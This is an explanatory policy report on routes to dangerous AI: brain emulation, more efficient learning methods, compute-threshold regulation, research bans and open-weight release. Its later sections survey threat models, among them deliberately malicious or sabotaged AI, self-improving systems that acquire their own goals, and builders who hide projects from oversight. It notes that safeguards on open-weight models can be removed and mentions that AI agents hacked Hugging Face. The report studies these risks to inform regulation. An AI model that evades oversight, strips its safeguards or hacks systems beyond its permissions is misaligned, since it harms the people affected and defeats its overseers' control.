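Maps of mammal brains are far less complete. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. The largest mapped human sample is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the brain, and scientists have fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

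The cost of mapping neurons is falling quickly, though. Each neuron in the 1986 worm map cost about $16,500 in today's money, compared with around $100 in recent work on small animals. The short summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects a fall towards $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $86 billion, which is roughly where the common estimate of $100 billion comes from.

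The projection assumes that software will take over proofreading, in which people correct the places where the tracing program has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread. A mouse neuron has far more branches and can take 40 hours or more. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the entire map could cost $100 million because of three advances. A Google program cuts the human work about 80-fold, protein labels give each neuron its own colour, and a gel swells brain tissue until ordinary light microscopes can show its synapses. Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain this way, so the figure for humans is based on a mouse estimate that is itself an extrapolation.

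Some projects that sound like human brain emulation have a different aim. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford University plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from about 14,000 hours of imaging of roughly 100 people. The scanners work from outside the skull, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), and cannot pick out single neurons. The result may be very useful to doctors, but by the definitions above it will be a simulation rather than an emulation.

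### Why recordings of activity lag behind

A connectome shows which neurons connect but gives much less information about how each one behaves. Two neurons with the same shape can respond differently because of their chemistry. Scientists therefore also need recordings of neural activity to set the numbers in a model.

Mapping a brain's structure has a great advantage over recording its activity, because mapping can be done on preserved tissue. A laboratory can spend years slicing and imaging one brain, and can buy more microscopes to go faster. Recording has to be done in a living animal, in every neuron at once, and fast enough to catch each signal.

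All the available methods of recording neurons have drawbacks. Electrodes are fast, but they usually record about 1,000 neurons and damage the tissue they pass through. Scientists can also engineer neurons to glow when active and film them. This covers up to a million cells, but the film is usually too slow to catch individual signals, and light doesn't travel far through brain tissue. The animal often has to keep its head still, so the recordings miss most of its normal behaviour.

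The best recordings of a mouse brain measure about a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Schons assumes that a complete recording needs 200 readings a second from every neuron. A mouse would then need 14 billion readings a second, 700 times as many as today's best recordings take, and a human would need 17.2 trillion, 860,000 times as many. Even for the worm, the best recordings cover about half of the neurons for a few minutes, partly because its head swings too quickly to follow.

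Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record a whole mammal brain neuron by neuron in the foreseeable future. They propose recording neural activity and scanning the brain in the same small animals, learning to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then applying those predictions to larger brains. One group has already recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned the same fish's brain. If the predictions are poor, even a perfect map of a human brain won't produce a working emulation.

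### The fly that Eon "uploaded"

The field's boldest claim yet came on 8 March 2026, when Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly" and gave its "behavior accuracy" as 91% (Andregg, 2026). In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it works. The team combined a published model of the fly's brain with a published model of its body. When the virtual fly touches sugar, software activates the brain model's taste neurons. Each model neuron keeps a running total of the signals it receives and fires if the total gets high enough. Without new signals, the total gradually fades. The software then reads a few neurons that carry commands to the body, such as "turn" or "groom", and adjusts the body's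 movements. The loop repeats every 15 milliseconds.

Eon acknowledges that the virtual fly is incomplete. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. The virtual fly can't learn, doesn't get hungry or tired, and its vision has almost no effect on its behaviour. The brain model mainly determines when the fly walks, turns, grooms or feeds. Separate controllers, which engineers had trained beforehand to imitate real flies walking, move the legs.

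Before Eon gave the model a body, researchers compared its activity during feeding and grooming with recordings from real flies, and the two matched reasonably well. This match is better evidence of a faithful copy than the video is, because it concerns what happens inside the brain.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed why a convincing video proves so little. They linked the connectome of the worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly's body. The body sent sensory signals to the worm's neurons. Between the worm's output and the fly's legs they placed an ordinary artificial neural network, which they trained by reward until the fly walked.

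The fly walked very realistically, though its "brain" came from a worm, which crawls. The worm's neurons only had to supply signals that varied with what the body was doing, and the trained network learned to turn those signals into steps. Brunton's team calls the result biologically meaningless. The journal eLife, which published the study in August 2026, rated the evidence solid but asked for more analysis and a clearer description of the methods.

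Brunton had released an early version in response to Eon's announcement, about two weeks after it. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network connected to the same body might also produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, who co-wrote the 2025 report, agreed that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy" and preferred to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

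Eon's brain model may still contribute something, but the experiment shows that anyone who claims to have copied a brain should replace the connectome with a random one and check that the behaviour gets worse. They should also compare the model's internal activity with the animal's, including after switching off particular neurons. A regulator would need the same tests, because any argument that an emulated person is safe, or has rights, depends on the copy being faithful. Conversational tests wouldn't be enough, because an AI system trained to talk like a particular person could pass them all without copying anything in that person's brain.

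### Would a copied brain be safer?

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the safety of three kinds of AGI: one that programmers design from scratch, one that borrows some of the brain's principles, and an emulation of a particular person. It ranks emulation as the safest, AI designed from scratch second, and brain-inspired AI as the most dangerous. Borrowing from the brain makes a system messier and harder to align with human values, but a nearly complete copy already has those values.

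Eth gave several more reasons to prefer emulation. Psychologists know how to screen people for antisocial tendencies. An emulated person would start with roughly human abilities and would find it hard to improve quickly because brains are so tangled. This would give others time to step in. Emulations of wise and ethical people, thinking much faster than we do, could work out how to build designed AGI safely.

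The philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, was less keen. Bostrom argued that designed AGI will eventually be more powerful than emulations, so people will have to go through that dangerous transition anyway, and getting emulation first adds another. Efforts to reach emulation might also produce brain-inspired AI by accident. Eth took this second point seriously and proposed avoiding the problem by speeding up work on tiny probes that can record inside living brains. Eth thought emulation would need these probes and brain-inspired AI probably wouldn't.

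Eth's ranking looks weaker than it did in 2017. Eth thought it would be extremely difficult to explain values such as fairness to a designed AI, but language models have since learned a lot about human values from text, in detail. An AI with this knowledge may still not act on it, so alignment remains a problem, but emulation has lost part of its advantage. Eth also assumed that small mistakes in a copy wouldn't matter much because brains tolerate small disturbances. Brains do survive injuries surprisingly well, but a small dose of a drug can change someone's judgement or mood, so a slightly inaccurate copy of a kind person might not be kind.

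### The case against emulation research

Some writers on AI safety develop Bostrom's worry into a general argument against the research. Emulation needs many separate advances, and scientists will understand parts of how brains learn well before anyone can copy a whole person. AI companies are very good at turning such ideas into products, and could use them to build powerful systems with none of the human values that were the point of copying a brain. A project that stalls most of the way through would therefore do harm without delivering the benefit.

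In their view, using machine learning to fill gaps in the data makes this worse. If engineers don't know how a type of neuron changes over a week, they can train a substitute until the whole model performs well. But good performance is much easier to train for than resemblance to a person, so each patch makes the system more capable and less human. The digital sphinx is a small example of such a patch.

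One good reply is that research on wiring alone doesn't reveal how neurons learn, so mapping may be much less risky than work on learning rules. Some who accept the general argument still support mapping. Another good reply is that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience in recent years. Investors seem to think it could borrow more. In June 2026 the start-up Flourish raised $500 million to develop brain-inspired AI that uses less electricity, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). That equals the estimate of the world's annual funding for basic neuroscience in the summary of the 2025 report.

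The argument is strongest if the brain's learning methods would greatly help AI developers. It is much weaker if developers can reach AGI without those methods, as progress in 2026 suggests they can. Regulators could reasonably watch research on learning rules more closely and leave brain mapping alone, at least while the maps are of flies and fish.

### Could emulation arrive in time to matter?

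Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fly, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, a mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human in the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these estimates optimistic and says the human one could be 20 to 50 years too early. The first human emulation would probably be a generic brain that combines data from many people and has no one person's memories.

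Few AI forecasters expect AGI to take that long. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a detailed assessment from 2026, concludes that AGI will almost certainly come first. AGI could speed up brain research, but chemistry limits how fast anyone can prepare tissue or grow neurons. The assessment therefore estimates that the first human emulation would follow AGI by six months if everything goes right, and more realistically by over a year.

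It also finds that running an emulation would take about 20,000 high-end AI chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. With today's connections between chips, the emulation could think at most about five times as fast as a person, whereas Eth had relied on a forecast of 1,000 times. At five times human speed, a team of emulations would lose most of the speed advantage that was supposed to help it make designed AGI safe.

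The cost argument against emulated workers weakens as computing gets cheaper. If computation per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, the trend given earlier, the $40,000 cost will fall to about $12 in 20 years. Emulated workers would be cheap by the late 2040s, so the case against them depends on AGI arriving much sooner.

According to the assessment, early spending on emulation could pay off only if governments halted AI development worldwide, the halt lasted until emulation was ready, and emulated people made the eventual transition much safer, a combination that is unlikely. The assessment also estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, which, if right, greatly weakens the case that the research is harmful. Both estimates are rough guesses, but they suggest that emulation research deserves neither a crash programme nor a ban.

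### What a regulator could target

Scanning is the easiest part of the project to detect. According to the same assessment, imaging a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 specialised microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 people to prepare the tissue. Manufacturers make a few hundred suitable microscopes a year, so they would notice an order that large long before the project began. A government could require a licence for any project of this size and ask who the donor was, what they had agreed to, and who would get the data.

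The data is harder to control once it exists. The raw images of a human brain would fill about a billion one-terabyte drives, which would make them hard to steal, but the wiring diagram extracted from them might fit on a few thousand. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that within weeks of the publication of the fly's small map, programmers had put versions of it into Minecraft, Doom and web browsers. This did no harm, and open data is a large part of why the field moves quickly. But publishing a human map would be as irreversible as releasing a model's weights, so any restriction has to come before publication.

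Governments already have some influence over brain emulation through research grants. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, many of them on public grants. Public funders could ask applicants which results might help AI developers, and agree with them in advance on what to publish. This wouldn't cover privately funded work, such as Flourish, which has investors, or Stanford's project, which relies on donors and hasn't disclosed its budget.

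Emulating a person's brain raises the question of legal standing more directly than the other routes do. Developers can test ordinary models with simulated attacks, retrain them, copy them and switch them off, and European law requires some of these measures for the most capable models. Doing the same to a conscious copy of a human being could amount to torture or killing.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) explores this conflict through an imaginary emulation called Emma, which a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first Emma is too incoherent to have clear beliefs or desires. Later Emma's intelligence passes the benchmarks that trigger safety requirements, and the company must decide what it may do to Emma to meet them. Since Emma is a blend of many people, no single donor's consent settles the matter. Scientists already treat simpler models without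 this concern. The paper cites researchers who simulated brain networks in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that virtual experiments have no limits.

Legislators could require an ethics review before anyone runs a human-scale emulation, as they do for experiments on people, without first settling what consciousness is. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno suggests something similar in The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*. Companies would assess the consequences before each critical step, under standards like those for drug trials, and a government agency would perhaps check that they had done so. Moreno points out that scientists faced strict rules if they put human neurons into a monkey embryo, while engineers trying to build a humanlike mind faced none. The essay is older than the EU AI Act, but the gap remains for emulation.

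### Why training compute is the wrong measure

An emulation built from a scan involves hardly any training that would count toward a compute threshold, because the donors did the learning during their lives. Its developers might use some computation to fit the model to recordings, and a court might treat this as training, but the amount would have little to do with how capable the emulation was.

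An emulation would use most of its computation while running, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 counts that computation. At 10^19 FLOP/s, it would perform 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold for training, in about 12 days. Aguirre's proposed cap on running a system would apply to the emulation but wouldn't restrict it, because the cap is ten times the speed the emulation needs.

Lowering the figures wouldn't help, because the computation an emulation needs depends on how much biological detail it simulates, not on how capable it is. In Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, a model that tracks the electrical activity inside each neuron takes 10,000 times as much computation as one that tracks only each neuron's signals, yet the two would be equally capable if both were faithful copies of the same brain.

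In the EU, an emulated person could fit the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, and the Commission could then designate it as a systemic risk regardless of its training compute. But that wouldn't cover an emulation that a laboratory kept for its own research.

A better trigger would be the share of a human brain that a project plans to map in enough detail to show its synapses. A 1% threshold would not affect any current research, because the largest human sample mapped this way so far is about 14,000 times smaller than that. Samples from different people would have to count toward the same total. Otherwise, a project could assemble a generic human brain from many donors without mapping 1% of any one donor's brain.

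## What if a far more efficient way of learning is discovered?

A child learns to talk after hearing perhaps tens of millions of words, while developers train leading AI models on trillions. If somebody found a method that learned as efficiently as a child and ran on ordinary chips, training a human-level system might cost about a million dollars. Regulators would find this much harder to monitor than scaling, because thousands of groups could afford to train one and none would need a large data centre.

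Genewein and colleagues distinguish this kind of paradigm shift from improvements to today's method, such as better memory. They expect a shift mainly if developers run out of improvements. The rapid progress of 2026 therefore gives the big companies less reason to look for a new method, but other researchers are still looking.

### Where a new method might come from

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects the new method to resemble the brain's. He uses "brain-like AGI" to mean AI that uses the brain's learning principles without copying anyone's brain, so its builders wouldn't need a connectome. Eth ranked this kind of AGI as the most dangerous.

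Byrnes restated his argument in 2025. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts with almost no built-in knowledge. The instructions for this algorithm have to fit in about 25,000 genes, which also describe the rest of the body, so he infers that it is fairly simple. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but none has yet led to a useful program.

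Critics answer that the brain looks messier than a language model. Some also suspect that what language models lack comes from older parts of the brain below the cortex. If so, AGI could be a language model with some additions.

In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), Byrnes doubts that language models can build up knowledge by themselves. He says they get most of their power by imitating people, after training on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data. He doubts that millions of them, sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years with no new human text, would invent science as our ancestors did. A model can work with a new idea while it is in the context window, the text the model handles at one time, but the idea doesn't enter the model's weights. Developers could train the model on its own conclusions, but Byrnes expects it to absorb its mistakes too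 and eventually get worse.

Developers usually update a model by retraining it on the old material along with the new. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the news site Transformer, compares this to relearning to drive from the first lesson in order to learn parallel parking.

Yann LeCun objects that predicting words teaches a system too little about the physical world. He favours world models, networks that learn, largely from video, how an action will change a situation. His designs predict a compressed description of what comes next and ignore irrelevant details, such as the exact movement of leaves. The system can then try out plans internally before acting. Genewein and colleagues also consider world models important, but discuss them mainly as an extension of today's systems. If that is right, the big companies could add them using the chips they already have, and regulators would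 hardly need to treat them as a separate route.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed letting computers search for the learning method, using an "AI-generating algorithm" that would look for good network structures, learning rules and practice tasks. Clune doubted that people could do this by hand, because they would have to invent dozens or hundreds of components and make them work together. In computer vision, researchers first tried to write whole programs by hand, then designed only the visual features, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything, which worked better. Clune expected computer-discovered learning algorithms to replace hand-designed ones in the same way.

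Such a search can succeed, since evolution produced the human mind, but Clune notes that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". Clune's search would need a great many chips, even if the method it found needed very few, so regulators would have a better chance of noticing the search than Byrnes's brain-inspired research.

### What the results of 2026 suggest

Byrnes used to predict that language models would plateau. He withdrew the word in the 2026 interview, since even chess programs keep getting better at chess, and conceded that the models' abilities would probably have surprised him. He still thinks the models will never match some of the brain's abilities.

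Later in 2026, AI systems proved the results in mathematics and computer science described earlier. Genewein and colleagues add that one system found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. Byrnes had attributed AI's success at Olympiad mathematics to the tens of thousands of published problems and the limited number of techniques for solving them. AI's solutions to open research problems are much harder to explain this way.

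However, mathematics has an unusually good way to check answers. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies are interested in the subject because they see its precision, combined with the insights of machine learning, as the key to general intelligence. Byrnes points out that people invented mathematics without proof-checking software. The 2026 results therefore don't refute his claim that language models can't accumulate reliable knowledge without outside help. They also provide little evidence about LeCun's objection, because most proofs don't require knowledge of the physical world.

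Clune's idea has partly come true through automated research. AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in training a neural network. But as the TasteVal results suggested, they seem better at improving known methods than at inventing new ones.

The 2026 results make it less likely that AGI needs a new method, but they don't show whether a much cheaper method exists. A cheap method would matter to regulators even if today's expensive one had already produced AGI, because it would let thousands more groups build AGI.

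### How much computation is in a human lifetime?

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the speed a computer would need to match the brain. Carlsmith was estimating the speed needed to do the same tasks, which may be far less than the speed needed to copy the brain's workings. He thought it "more likely than not" that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough with the right software. That is the full speed of one chip in the earlier examples. Thirty years last about 10^9 seconds, so a brain at that speed would reach adulthood after:

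10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's. At the prices used earlier, it would cost about $1.4 million, and 100 chips could finish it in 116 days. The developer would probably be subject only to the EU's lighter duties, and California's law on frontier models wouldn't apply.

Today's methods don't produce AGI with a human lifetime's worth of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about four human lifetimes by this measure, and R1 is not AGI.

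The example is also very uncertain. Carlsmith estimated 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s based on how neurons signal and learn, and he put the chance that matching the brain would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%.

| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Compared with the law |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | A thousandth of the EU threshold |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | A tenth of the EU threshold |
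| 10^17 | 10^26 | Equal to California's threshold |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 10,000 times California's threshold |

The calculation also leaves out evolution, which had already shaped the newborn brain's structure, learning rules and drives. Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress by comparing it with biology, estimated that evolution used about 10^41 FLOP. A later review put the upper bound at 2 × 10^40, which is still 200 trillion times California's threshold. Nobody could repeat that much computation, but researchers may not need to, because they can plan ahead and study brains that already exist.

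Failed experiments would also add to the cost. Suppose researchers tried 1,000 designs, each at a hundredth of full scale, before one worked. The trials would use 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much as the final run, and cost about $14 million. That is too much for most university groups but affordable for a well-funded start-up. A law that counts the computation behind each model would probably miss most of that computation.

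### Could a small group get there first?

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need even less computation than the example suggests. In 2025 he guessed that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to both train and run it. He thought that once the new method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take no more than about 30 person-years of work. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system. He put its arrival "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

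The history of language models is a partial test of this view. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in efficiency to many small changes that add up, which would favour companies with large research staffs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes most of the progress to a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. The important innovations it tested in small models could explain less than a tenfold gain, although an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

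The biggest of these changes was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out how its advantage over the older LSTM design grew:

| Computation used for training | Advantage of the Transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6 times |
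| 10^17 FLOP | 28 times |
| The scale of its introduction in 2017 | About 91 times (extrapolated) |

A small group could have discovered the Transformer, since it was already six times as efficient in a tiny experiment, but getting the full benefit took a great many chips. DeepSeek-V3 was also efficient but still needed a lot of computing power. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while a comparable Meta model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. According to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, DeepSeek's most important innovations also work best at large scale.

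Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, interprets this history differently. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have produced only about a tenfold gain. One of his examples is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold saving. He tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 2.5 to software tuned to the hardware and 5 to better learning algorithms. If researchers usually get close to the best version of a method soon after finding it, a new method might also need little refinement before it became powerful. Byrnes doesn't regard this as strong evidence.

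The history of language models can't settle the question because those models rely on methods that need enormous amounts of data and computation, and Byrnes expects the new method to need neither. He concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, though wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin did.

Even if Byrnes is right, a small group would keep its lead only while its method stayed secret. If the method were 1,000 times as efficient as today's, 100 chips could do the work of 100,000, but a company that learned of the method could run it on 100,000 chips. It seems more likely that a small team would publish the idea and a large company would use it to build the first powerful system, much as OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, which Google researchers had published. Regulators would then have some warning, as long as somebody recognised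 the idea's importance.

### Rules that don't depend on computation

A law could apply to any system that passes certain tests of ability, however little computation it took to train, so it would cover dangerous models that compute thresholds miss. Small developers would have to test models that are nearly always harmless, although a short screening test could exempt most of them. The law would also apply only after training, when a dangerous system would already exist. Systems that keep learning are even harder to regulate this way, since one that fails a test in March might learn the skill by June. Regulators would need to repeat the tests for as long as anyone used such a system.

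Governments could get earlier warning by requiring developers to report surprising gains in efficiency. For example, a developer might have to tell a regulator in confidence if a new method matched a standard model with a tenth of the computation. The Transformer would have missed this threshold in an experiment of 10^15 FLOP but easily met it at 10^17. Gains can also be smaller than expected, as when Gundlach and colleagues combined several changes that should together have made training 3.5 times as efficient and the improvement was only 1.3 times. The rule should therefore require results at more than one scale.

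The standard model would need frequent updates. Otherwise, at the threefold annual rate used earlier, ordinary progress would trigger the rule within about two years. Progress may be faster for developers who are only catching up with an existing model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, gives a best guess of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. At 20-fold a year, routine work would trigger the rule after about nine months. The regulator would also accumulate valuable secrets that foreign spies would want to steal.

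The companies also need to protect such secrets. A learning method may fit on a few pages and in an employee's memory, so it is easier to steal than a model's weights. A law could require developers to limit who knows the full method, vet those people and keep the code on isolated computers. This would slow research, because colleagues could share less, and would make it harder for outsiders to check safety claims. It also wouldn't stop a researcher who wants to publish the method.

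### MIRI's proposal to restrict research

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the figure from the brain example, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are worth about $500,000 in total, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At about 10^15 FLOP/s each, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

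Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better algorithms could make even these limits too high. Steady progress would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and a sudden advance could do so with little warning. The Transformer alone was worth about two years of normal progress. Scher and colleagues also worry that a new paradigm might need far less computation from the start.

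The restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training it across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide which research to monitor and which to prohibit. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The ban could later extend to brain-inspired AI and even connectomics if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

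Forethought's analysis weakens one part of this argument. If most algorithmic gains appear only when training runs grow, a firm cap on computation would prevent many of them and make a research ban less necessary. A ban would also work poorly if computation kept growing, because large experiments would make the missing improvements obvious. But Forethought draws these conclusions from language models, so they offer little reassurance about a new paradigm that works well on a few chips.

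### Scientific freedom and enforcement

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think the risk of extinction justifies them. They cite several precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovers it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors from disclosing or using their inventions.

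These precedents are legally shaky. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates free speech. The government also used arms-export rules to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. The software spread anyway, and a federal court ruled against the restrictions on free-speech grounds.

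A ban on AI research would also affect far more ordinary science than nuclear secrecy does. A method that learns better from a handful of medical scans might learn better from any kind of data, so the exemption for medical research could be hard to apply. AI safety researchers need to understand new learning methods too, and a ban on publication would leave fewer of them able to spot problems.

Enforcement would be hardest against the small groups that make this route worrying. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of them critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a project on an alternative paradigm might involve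 only a few researchers using commonly available hardware.

Byrnes considers work on new paradigms the most dangerous kind of AI research, but he thinks a ban on experiments with toy models is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He adds that many researchers doing this work sincerely present it as a contribution to safety, because they hope to replace language models with something more controllable. A regulator would have trouble telling which of them were right.

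Voluntary limits would be much less burdensome. After a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975, biologists accepted guidelines that ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA, including some that used genes for toxins. AI conferences and funders could similarly ask researchers who find a very large gain in efficiency to withhold the details while a few others check the result. This wouldn't stop a group that wanted to build a powerful system in secret, but it could delay the spread of a discovery made by researchers with no such plan.

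## How can open release lead to dangerous general-purpose AI?

Publishing a learning method helps other people build a capable system, while publishing a model's weights gives them one that already works. This can go wrong in several ways:

- Somebody builds a system to do harm and then releases it.
- A developer releases a model in good faith, but its safeguards fail or somebody removes them.
- A developer releases an ordinary model, and other people combine it with tools, data or other models into something dangerous.

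Nearly all the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns models that companies released in good faith. The older literature worried more about malicious builders.

### When and how a system becomes dangerous

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted the possibilities by when a system becomes dangerous and what causes it. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, gave examples of each:

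| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Somebody designs the system to do harm, or sabotages it | Somebody hacks a safe system or gives it harmful orders |
| By mistake | The system has bugs, or goals that don't match what people want | The system misunderstands a command, or a user gives a foolish one |
| Environment | The system comes from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray changes a bit in the computer's memory |
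| The system's own development | A self-improving system acquires its own goals as it grows | A superhuman system keeps changing, or safe AIs become dangerous as a group |

A system built to do harm belongs in the top left cell. A published model whose safeguards have been removed belongs in the top right, because it was safe, or at least safer, when its developer released it. If the safeguards don't work, the cause is a mistake.

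Dangerous combinations are harder to classify as deliberate or accidental. Some are deliberate, and Yampolskiy expected these to become easier to create with ready-made software to which users would "just add goals". But individually safe AIs could also become dangerous as a group without anyone intending harm.

The taxonomy fits open models less well because it is based on a single moment of deployment. Anyone who downloads a model can change it and deploy the result. If a law requires a safety test before deployment, the developer will test its own version, but someone else may create a dangerous version later.

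Yampolskiy considered deliberate malice the most important problem in AI safety and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault on purpose. A system designed to be dangerous isn't covered by the sceptics' common objection that the predicted dangers of AI are side effects of particular designs and may never appear. However, Yampolskiy mostly addresses how bad such a system would be, not how likely anyone is to build one.

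### Who would build a malevolent system?

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists groups that might try to build dangerous AI, including armed forces, governments that want to dominate others, companies trying to destroy their competitors, criminals, doomsday cults, and AI safety researchers who want to justify their funding.

They think such a group would benefit most from a lack of expert oversight and from secrecy. A board that reviewed research proposals could slow a dangerous project, so the group would try to stop governments from creating such a board. It might spread doubt about whether AI is dangerous, or persuade one small country to stay out of a treaty. Keeping its source code closed would let the group work unobserved, and it could use trade secrecy or national security as an excuse.

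Pistono and Yampolskiy see openness mainly as a defence, because more people have tried to fix bugs in ordinary software than to exploit them. But they concede that open AI code could help people with little technical skill turn a safe product into a malevolent one, and they don't know how to prevent this.

Openness does less to make neural networks safe than it does for ordinary software. A programmer can find a malicious instruction by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of weights in the same way, so sabotage could go unnoticed even in a public model. Most people install security updates to protect themselves, but an attacker has no reason to replace a dangerous model with a safer one.

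Most of the people on the list couldn't afford to train a leading model from scratch. The governments and companies that could would probably want to keep a malicious system for themselves. So for now, a malicious group is much more likely to modify a model that somebody else has published. This could change as the cost of matching an existing model falls.

### What changes once the weights are public

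Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't withdraw the model, watch for misuse, block dangerous requests or ban users. All of these depend on controlling access, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). People can run their copies on private computers, where nobody else sees what they ask.

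Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but anyone with the weights can often undo this easily. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists hostile prompts (CAISI, 2026). Safety then depends on whoever runs the model, and an attacker has no reason to keep the safeguards that a hospital would want.

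When Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, it acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then released them under the permissive MIT licence. The delay gave some defenders a little time, but the release still can't be undone.

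The lack of outside control is also why many people want open models. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work, and the supplier can't change or withdraw it. Researchers can study the model's internals, which helps some kinds of safety research. Axios reports that Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents hacked in July, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack after guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests.

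### How far open models trail closed ones

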